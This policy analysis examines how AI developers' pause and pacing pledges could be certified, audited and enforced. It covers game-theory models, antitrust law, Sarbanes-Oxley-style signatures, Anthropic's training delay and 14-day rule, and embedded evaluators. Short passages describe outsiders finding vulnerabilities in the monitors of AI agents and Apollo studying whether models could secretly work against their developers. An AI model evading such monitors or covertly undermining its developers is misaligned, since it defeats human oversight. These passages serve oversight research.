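The shrinking warning time also affects how often a certificate needs checking. At the start of Gan's pause, a six-month gap between audits is well within the warning time. By month 24, a follower that began cheating the day after one audit could overtake the leader before the next. A long pledge would need increasingly frequent audits or an earlier end date.

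### Sanctions on those who promised

A sanction can fall only on the developer that cheated, while ending an agreement also hurts the developers that kept it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares sanctions on developers that break a safety commitment with sanctions on every developer that takes risks.

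In their model, two developers race for a large prize over an average of 100 rounds. Safe development costs money and takes longer, but a developer that skips it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. The researchers simulated 100 players, who tended to copy whichever strategies earned most, to see which strategies spread.

The result depends on the risk of disaster. In the main runs, unsafe developers moved 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two unsafe developers share the prize in two-thirds of the time, so together they do better than two safe developers as long as the risk is below one-third. If the risk is above about 78 percent, developers choose safety without any sanction. In the dilemma zone between these values, both developers would do better by being safe, but unsafe strategies spread. The zone where developers choose safety without sanctions disappears as the number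 of developers grows.

When all unsafe developers faced strong sanctions that were little burden to impose, the sanctions also suppressed risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where taking risks would have left developers better off. Han and colleagues call this harm over-regulation. In the voluntary version, a developer chooses whether to commit to safety, and the commitment binds only if its rival also commits. Sanctions fall only on developers that commit and then act unsafely. Developers that openly refuse to commit go unpunished, so they prevail in the low-risk zone.

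In the dilemma zone, voluntary commitments reduced unsafe behaviour more than general sanctions did when punishment was only moderately effective. A developer willing to commit behaves safely if its rival also commits but races if the rival refuses, so the rival gains no advantage over it by refusing. The results were similar whether the rival or an outside institution imposed the sanction. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived.

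These results support rival-conditional pledges with penalties for breaking them, but I would not carry the warning about over-regulation over to frontier AI unchanged.

The model includes the unsafe developer's lost winnings in a disaster but not the harm to the public, which is why a risk of nearly one in three can count as low. If the danger is an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, the range of conditions in which sanctions on everyone do harm is much smaller and may not exist. The sanctions also depend on someone noticing the unsafe behaviour, so certificates would still need to be checked.

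### Getting everyone to start

A developer may be willing to hold back but afraid to go first. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no laboratory could be confident the others would follow.

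An assurance contract deals with this fear by binding nobody until enough parties have signed. Many crowdfunding sites work this way and charge backers only if a project reaches its target. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, accounting for at least 55 percent of global emissions, had joined. A developer that signs such a contract risks little, because it doesn't have to hold back if too few rivals sign.

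It is difficult to choose how many signatures the contract should require. Suppose there are six frontier developers. If the contract needs all six, any one of them can block it, but none can stay out and profit from the others' restraint. If it needs five, no single company can block it, but each would like to be the one left out. In either case, the contract only starts the agreement. Once it takes effect, every signatory is as tempted to cheat as before, and the agreement again depends on detecting cheating.

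### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The most detailed plan for a joint pause is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that fails. Other developers, once notified, would stop work on similar models. Investigators would then study the capability and put safeguards in place, and work would resume once the models met a safety threshold. The plan comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

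| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers only | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
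| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least, because a company under commercial pressure can ignore public opinion. A company could also break a pausing agreement and pay the penalty, so they suggested large penalties tied to revenue. They thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance between what would be useful and what developers might accept, and they wanted a legal requirement in the long run.

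A mutual auditor could also shorten L, because it would have access to every participant's models. But it might miss a model that a company had never shown it, and would need some information about the company's computing power or staff to find it.

If one failed test can trigger a pause for everyone, companies have a reason to raise false alarms. A leading developer might fake a failed test to hold back its competitors, and a trailing one might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommended transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a result would probably require several teams to cooperate. Honest mistakes also do damage, because people may ignore a justified warning after several pauses over models that turn out to be harmless.

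A false report of cheating can do even more harm, because it can end the whole agreement. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so an auditor could mistake permitted work for a secret advance. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance each quarter that a false alarm ends the agreement. In the repeated game, this reduces d from 0.9 to 0.855. The bound on g/c falls from 9 to 5.9 if rivals discover real cheating after one quarter, and from 1.9 to about 1.1 if they need four.

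Developers could investigate an alarm before ending the agreement, and they would need to if something as minor as a missed certificate could raise one. But a developer that is cheating gains time while the others investigate, so the investigation needs a short deadline.

### The antitrust objection

Competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, regardless of justification, and agreements between competitors to restrict output are a standard example.

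Felstead applied this law to the versions of coordinated pausing. Voluntary pausing carries little legal risk because each company decides alone. A pausing agreement carries the most, since a court could see it as a plain restriction of output. The mutual auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. If Congress required the pause, the risk would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

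Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the industry, but a company would have to litigate for years to find out and could owe triple damages if it lost.

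This conflicts with the repeated game. Firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they also help to prove that an agreement exists. The wording of a deal also matters. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says a court would see a joint promise to slow down very differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timetables.

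Some experienced antitrust lawyers think the danger is overstated. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the official now in charge, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that has a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

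Officials have shown less sympathy for an antitrust exemption. In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

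Much of this disagreement comes from treating all cooperation on safety alike. Federal guidance from 2014 already reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, and sharing safety test results is fairly similar. But as Mondaq notes, that guidance doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A pledge to pause if rivals do concerns both, so the antitrust objection to it is much stronger than the objection to sharing test results.

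Companies have little recent guidance on collaborating with competitors. The government withdrew its 2000 guidelines on the subject, including the safe harbours for arrangements it was unlikely to challenge, according to the think tank ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The FTC and the Justice Department asked for views on new guidance in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create safe harbours for AI safety. A lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

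Until the law is clearer, a developer is probably safest if it writes its own pledge without consulting rivals and sends its certificates to an independent auditor or a government agency. The auditor could then publish whether each developer had kept its pledge, without revealing training plans or release dates. Each developer would still have to decide for itself whether to keep holding back, which lowers the legal risk but leaves any of them free to stop.

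## What a periodic self-certificate says and when it can be believed

In the made-up pledge described earlier, outside experts test each new model for two months before release, and every six months the chief executive certifies that this has happened. If the chief executive certifies only that the company "has honoured its testing commitment", an auditor cannot tell which models the certificate covers, how long the testers had, or whether customers received the version they tested. A useful certificate has to include these details, stated precisely enough that someone could prove them wrong if they were false.

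### One certification cycle

Suppose the certificate covers 1 January to 30 June. The pledge should fix these dates in advance, because a company that chose its own period could end it the day before an awkward release. The pledge also needs a rule for models that testers receive in one period and the company releases in the next. If testers receive a model on 20 May and the company releases it on 10 July, ten days too early, the breach happens in July and belongs in the second certificate. Without a rule, the company could leave the breach out of both.

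For each model released in the period, the certificate would give the date testers got access, the release date and an identifier for the version they tested. The version matters because a developer can continue training a model after the testers finish. This pledge also depends on three rivals doing the same, which the developer can't observe directly. If the developer skipped a test because a rival had stopped testing, it should report this in the certificate and include the evidence.

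Each date needs a record made at the time, such as an access log or an invoice. It helps if a second party holds a matching record. Testers keep their own logs, for example, so a developer would need the testers' help to backdate their access. Tax authorities rely on the same principle, since people misreport far less of the income that an employer also reports.

The signer should have the power to stop a release, because a head of safety without that power would be vouching for other people's decisions. At Anthropic, the natural signers would be the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

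The certificate then goes to the auditor or agency by a set date, say 30 July. The recipient's first task is to check on 31 July whether it has arrived, which takes no expertise. The recipient can publish the signer's name, the models covered and whether the company kept its pledge, while keeping the supporting records confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a fair case for this division, noting that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive.

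Some certificates will contain honest mistakes. If correcting a mistake is punished as severely as lying, employees who find an error will keep quiet about it. But a company that is never penalized for corrections can sign carelessly and correct whatever errors others discover. A reasonable rule would excuse corrections that a company makes before anyone asks, and would keep the original certificate public beside the corrected one.

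Anthropic already does some of this with its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of a goal set on 19 February, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic would build its own method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards. The method had to match the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding them, and a report would compare the two sets of findings. Anthropic recorded that it had completed the goal on 6 October, after a comparison with reward programmes run between April and September. Readers can see that Anthropic named its test in advance and finished early, but they have to trust the company about the result.

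### A signature with personal consequences

The best-known model for such a signature is the certification of American company reports. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual and quarterly reports. Under section 302, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, it omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading, and its accounts fairly present the company's finances. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.

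The officers also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated whether its procedures bring important information to them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. Ignorance is then a weaker excuse, because an executive who didn't know about a problem may have made a false statement about the procedures. Many executives therefore ask the managers below them to sign similar statements. At an AI developer, the people who run the computing clusters and approve releases could sign them.

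Under Section 906, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years.

Prosecutors still have to prove what the officer knew. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Company accounts are also prepared under established accounting rules and audited by an outside firm every year. An AI developer that copied only the signature would leave out much of what makes a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate credible.

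### What an unchecked signature tells an outsider

Suppose outsiders think there is a 70 percent chance that a developer has kept its pledge. A developer that kept it always signs, and one that broke it signs falsely with probability s. Once outsiders see a signature, the chance that the developer kept its pledge is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3s)

If every developer that broke its pledge signs anyway, s is 1 and the probability that a signer kept its pledge is still 70 percent, so outsiders have learned nothing from the certificate. If only one in five of those developers would sign, the probability rises to about 92 percent. A signature is informative only if dishonest developers have more reason than honest ones not to sign, and that reason is strong enough to stop some of them. It could be the risk of punishment, the work of forging records, or an executive's reluctance to lie.

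Even a certificate that no one checks has some value. It commits the company to a precise statement that a whistleblower can later contradict, and a missing certificate gives outsiders a reason to ask questions.

### How large the penalty has to be

A developer that has broken its pledge can admit it or sign a false certificate. Let G be the gain from the false certificate, such as the government contracts it preserves, and p the chance that someone catches the developer. A developer that gets caught forfeits G and pays a fine F. Compared with admitting the breach, the false certificate is worth on average

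(1 − p)G − pF

Honesty pays if this is zero or less, which means

F ≥ G(1 − p)/p

The table applies this to a gain of $100 million. Its last column covers a developer that keeps the gain even if it is caught. The false certificate is then worth G − pF, so the fine has to be at least G/p.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the developer forfeits the gain | Fine needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
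| 5% | $1.9 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $900 million | $1 billion |
| 25% | $300 million | $400 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $200 million |

The last column is more realistic for a developer that used a false certificate to get ahead in secret, because an agency can take back the developer's contract but not its technical lead.

Additional checking lowers the required fine most where there has been almost none. Raising the chance of detection from 5 to 10 percent lowers the fine by $1 billion in either column. Keeping records for longer also helps. If the chance of detecting a false certificate is 5 percent every six months, the chance over four years is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. The required fine then falls from $1.9 billion to just under $200 million, provided that the company fears a fine in four years as much as one today.

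The same formula shows why a personal signature is valuable. If a company stands to gain $100 million by lying, a $5 million fine deters it only if the chance of detection is above 95 percent. An officer who could protect a $2 million bonus by lying, but would lose both the bonus and $5 million if caught, should be honest if the chance of detection is above about 29 percent, even without the threat of prison. A personal signature helps less if the officer owns a large part of the company, as founders of AI developers often do.

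These calculations assume that the penalty applies only to lies. If an honest mistake could also cost the company $1.9 billion, its lawyers will try to keep out of the certificate anything that someone could prove wrong.

### False, vague and selectively true certificates

A certificate is false if it says that testers had every model for two months when they had one for only six weeks, and the testers' logs would show this. A vague certificate might instead say that testers had "a meaningful opportunity" to examine each model, a claim that could not be disproved from the logs. The recipient can ask for dates and treat a certificate without them as missing.

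A certificate that is accurate but leaves out something important is harder to catch. Suppose testers did have all three models for two months, but the company had switched off the tools that let customers' versions browse the web and run programs. Every date in the certificate would be correct, and the records would confirm them. The Sarbanes-Oxley wording about omissions would help, since the officer would be certifying that nothing important was missing. But someone would still have to discover the omission by looking beyond the records the company chose to list.

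Amodei has conceded that Anthropic's own reporting has this problem. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his September remark that the company's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law separate from its own scaling policy, and concludes that the company will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to. Having two documents isn't dishonest in itself, but a certificate should name the one it covers.

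### Anthropic's six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) described several voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards the rules Amodei wants for all frontier developers. Two are specific enough to certify. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model, and it would keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days.

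Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November ...", mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller internal research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

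The technology blog Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day pretraining began, and that the company alone would decide when its security and alignment were good enough. The blog accepted that something had changed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A critic quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and relabelled the delay as restraint.

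The months alone don't establish six weeks. A run planned for 30 November that starts on 1 January is only 32 days late, so a certificate needs both dates. After pretraining begins, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could sign something like this:

> We planned to begin pretraining our next model on date A, and filed that plan with the recipient beforehand. On date B we decided to postpone pretraining until we met the security and alignment requirements in Annex 1, which we have not changed since. We began on date C, at least 42 days after date A, having met every requirement. Annex 2 shows how we used the reserved computing power in the meantime. To our knowledge, no omission makes this statement misleading.

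Anthropic could truthfully sign the first sentence only if it had filed its plan with someone outside the company. The records it probably has could support much of the rest.

| Part of the claim | Records that could support it | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining was due to start in November | Dated plans and bookings of computing clusters | Whether the company would have been ready |
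| It started at least 42 days late | Cluster logs | Whether an earlier run was pretraining under another name |
| The reason was security and alignment | Minutes and messages from the time of the decision | Whether technical problems would have forced a delay anyway |
| The company met a higher standard before starting | Requirements written before the delay, with test results | Whether the requirements were demanding enough |

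The annex on computing power addresses a question raised on the forum LessWrong. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement there in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models. If so, it could spend the six weeks on their later training stages as part of its normal cycle. The dates in the certificate would all be true, but the company would have given up very little.

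Another commenter, Jacob Young, expected someone to blow the whistle if the pause was a cover for racing ahead, which amounts to guessing that p in the formula is high. He may be right about an outright invention, which many employees would recognise as a lie. A whistleblower is less likely if a schedule slipped for several reasons, because few employees would know which one was decisive. RogerDearnaley, also on the forum, pointed to steps that demand a greater sacrifice, including transferring researchers from capabilities to safety work. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff and is moving more than 100 others. Such transfers are better evidence of a change in priorities than a date that only the company knew, because the staff can say whether they happened.

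For future delays, Anthropic could register its plan without revealing it to rivals. It would put the start date, the requirements and a long random string in a file, then publish a hash, a short code computed from the file. Nobody could work out the date from the hash. When the company later released the file, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the contents had not changed. The recipient would have to accept only one plan per model, because otherwise a company could register several and reveal whichever suited it.

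Registration would also partly address a complaint by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee. After an earlier round of slowdowns, he told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. If a plan were registered before the decision to slow down, outsiders could at least compare the decision with the plan.

### The 14-day rule

The second measure applies to any model that "advances the frontier". For 14 days after training ends, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Employees may use it for safety and security work during that time if the company has cleared it for internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls the wait experimental and a small first step. The wait is meant to give people time to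 study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the shorter period to pressure on developers to balance safety against investors' demands.

A certificate for one model could read:

> We finished training this model at noon on date D. For the next 336 hours, no person or automated system in the company used the model, an earlier version of it or anything it had produced for research aimed at making future models more capable. The annex lists every job that used any of these during that time, its purpose and where its results went. Someone outside the capabilities teams approved each classification of a job as safety or security work before the job ran.

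The draft mentions earlier versions because the reported rule counts time from the end of training. If it didn't mention them, a nearly finished model could help with its successor the day before training ended, and the certificate wouldn't cover it. A recipient would also need a list of new models that Anthropic decided did not advance the frontier, since the rule doesn't apply to them.

Access logs could prove much of this if every use of the model went through one system. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun requiring restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. This should make a complete log easier to keep. But a log of who ran each job and when doesn't show what the job was for, which the rule depends on.

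Suppose the log for one model lists 1,000 jobs in the 14 days. Employees tested the model's safety in 700 of them and used it to find security flaws in 250. In the other 50, they used it to revise reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a future model will learn by trial and error, so that the future model would follow instructions more reliably. Anthropic has said it is reworking these environments to improve alignment, but a model that follows instructions better is also more useful. Whether the company kept its rule or broke it 50 times depends on whether those jobs count as alignment work or capabilities work. Anthropic decides how to classify them, and the log would be the same either way.

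A stricter rule could require any job whose results feed into the training of a future model to wait, whatever its purpose. The records could show whether it did. This would delay some real alignment work, but only by two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would do much more harm, and the case for an exemption would be stronger.

Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators check such claims. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they should verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", and called this the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable. In November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he asked for a law requiring developers to accept evaluators with "employee-like access" who can assess safety practices independently. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation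 by large tech companies as a complete solution". Tech Trenches found that the essay allows for an evaluator to judge whether work counts as safety or capabilities, but doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days, logs the jobs or publishes the log.

Anthropic could arrange such a check now. It announced in October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. After each waiting period, METR could draw 100 jobs at random from the log and label them without seeing the company's labels. If METR classed ten of the jobs Anthropic had labelled "safety" as capabilities work, the public would learn roughly how much of the company's compliance depended on its own definitions.

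## What outsiders can check inside an AI developer

Anyone can compare a developer's promises with what it has published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the 2023 commitments: the original fifteen and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

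OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent in Wang and colleagues' preprint and 54 percent in their conference version. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over 50 percent.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish any such evidence, so a company with excellent security that it doesn't disclose scores the same as a company with none. The researchers also relied on companies' own accounts, so a false description of a security programme could have earned a point.

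Companies have good reason to withhold security details that attackers could use, but they could at least state which measures they have. Wang and colleagues suggested that each company publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what it had done and whether it had changed its conduct as a result. A company's silence wasn't a warning sign under the 2023 commitments, but it would be if every signatory had to publish such a report.

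The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by a known date. METR posted a list of published frameworks on 8 February 2025, just before the French summit, and eight of the sixteen Seoul signatories appear in its summary of the list. Other scorecards are meant to measure quality. No developer received a grade above C+ in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Readers can tell from a framework whether it has thresholds and how vague they are, but not what the company did when a model came close to one.

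### Private documents and interviews

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much a private document can add to a published one. The published version stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

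The difference matters because roughly doubling the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR, which had read both versions, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

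The public sentence may have accurately summarized Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the doubt that a reader would have needed to know about to question the company's judgment. A signed certificate repeating the sentence would have left out the same doubt, and nobody limited to public documents could have discovered the omission.

Internal documents are most useful for checking pledges about decisions and procedures. Minutes can show that a board committee met, and messages sent at the time can show whether a company postponed training for the reason it later gave. But documents don't record what people avoided writing down, and an outsider who has to request documents by name can't request one they don't know exists.

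Interviews help fill these gaps. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal material, written answers to its questions and spoken answers from key employees. For a longer study in 2026, METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

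Fifteen interviews can reveal a widely known breach, provided the company doesn't choose whom the evaluators meet. If one employee in twenty knows that the company has broken a pledge, the chance that fifteen employees picked at random include at least one who knows is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent. If the company picks the fifteen, the chance may be zero. Someone who knows also has to be willing to talk, so the interviews should be private and the company should have no right to learn who said what.

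### Testing the models

Checking a capability condition requires access to the model itself. An outsider can test whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, or whether its safeguards withstand attack, without knowing much about the company. The main uncertainty is whether the company has supplied its most capable model.

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. Rivals suit this work because they have the necessary expertise and some motive to find faults, but the two companies tested only public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 was not yet available to test. A developer is unlikely to let a competitor study an unreleased model, although most pledges about training and internal use concern unreleased models.

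Outsiders can also test a company's controls. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That autumn, two people, one from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found vulnerabilities there too. These exercises are directly relevant to the first layer of the White House Accord, the controls meant to stop models from entering systems they shouldn't. A successful attack proves that a control can fail, but a failed three-week attempt by two people is much weaker evidence that it works.

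### Hidden training runs and relabelled research

A pledge to delay training or to stay under a limit is harder to check, because the breach may involve a model that outsiders have never heard of. An auditor can look for such a model by comparing the computing power a company has with the jobs it reports running.

A developer with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32 percent of the total. An auditor who can match 70 percent of the chip-hours to known jobs can rule out a secret run of that size on those chips. But if the developer has a million chips, the same run takes only 3.2 percent of the chip-hours, and the auditor has to account for almost 97 percent. Crashed jobs, idle chips and thousands of small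 experiments make this difficult even at an honest company.

The auditor also needs to know about every cluster the developer uses. Bills from cloud providers and electricity suppliers can help, because the developer can't alter the suppliers' copies. The bills won't expose a run disguised as other work on a declared cluster, so the auditor has to examine some of the jobs as well as total usage.

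Anthropic has already told METR about some models the public hadn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training in 2026, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. This is some evidence for the suspicion that the six-week delay barely set Anthropic back, but it doesn't show that the company spent the time on those models. Because the list of models came from the company, METR would need complete computing records to be confident that no others existed.

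Relabelled research is harder to detect because nothing is missing from the records. In the earlier example of the 14-day rule, 50 of 1,000 jobs might count as either alignment or capabilities work. An auditor who checks 20 jobs at random has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 50, and one who checks 100 is almost certain to. The auditor then has to decide what the jobs were for, perhaps by asking the people who ran them and seeing where the results went.

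Random sampling works much less well if the company broke its pledge with a single important job. A sample of 100 out of 1,000 jobs would miss it nine times in ten, but someone who works alongside the researchers may hear which experiment everyone is excited about and look it up.

### Embedded evaluators since September

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

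Anthropic has gone further towards keeping this promise. By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

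Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without approval, though those in the middle tier get less information. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. An evaluator's tier matters for a certificate because a company could hire one in the lowest tier, suppress an unfavourable report and still truthfully state that an outsider had examined its work.

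METR's critical findings about the August report came from work separate from the embedded programme. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the review had begun well before the programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The findings show what METR can do with private data, but they are not yet evidence of what its embedded team will be able to publish.

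OpenAI announced its programme with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

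The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with access "not comparable to" that of an employee. The nonprofit will see raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before answering), selected tests, and many transcripts from earlier training runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

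| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's risk assessment teams | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Payment | None | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs and workspace |
| Control over the report | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
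| Unreleased models | Access to internal systems, but not to model architecture | At least one to examine, but Transluce cannot publish results about it |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | That it disputes a redaction | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models seriously limits what the public can learn. For example, a pledge to keep a new model out of research for 14 days applies while the model is still internal, so even if Transluce had the logs and found a breach, it couldn't tell the public. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report. That gives the board a source of information besides management, but outsiders still have to rely on the board to act.

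Other evaluators at OpenAI face limits on whom they can talk to. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations. Both remarks are from an NPR story that Head Topics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

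The lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier, although new programmes need time to work out their rules and can't reasonably be expected to give full access on the first day. Transluce also plans to describe its working conditions using an existing standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so there is at least a common way to report how far an evaluation falls short.

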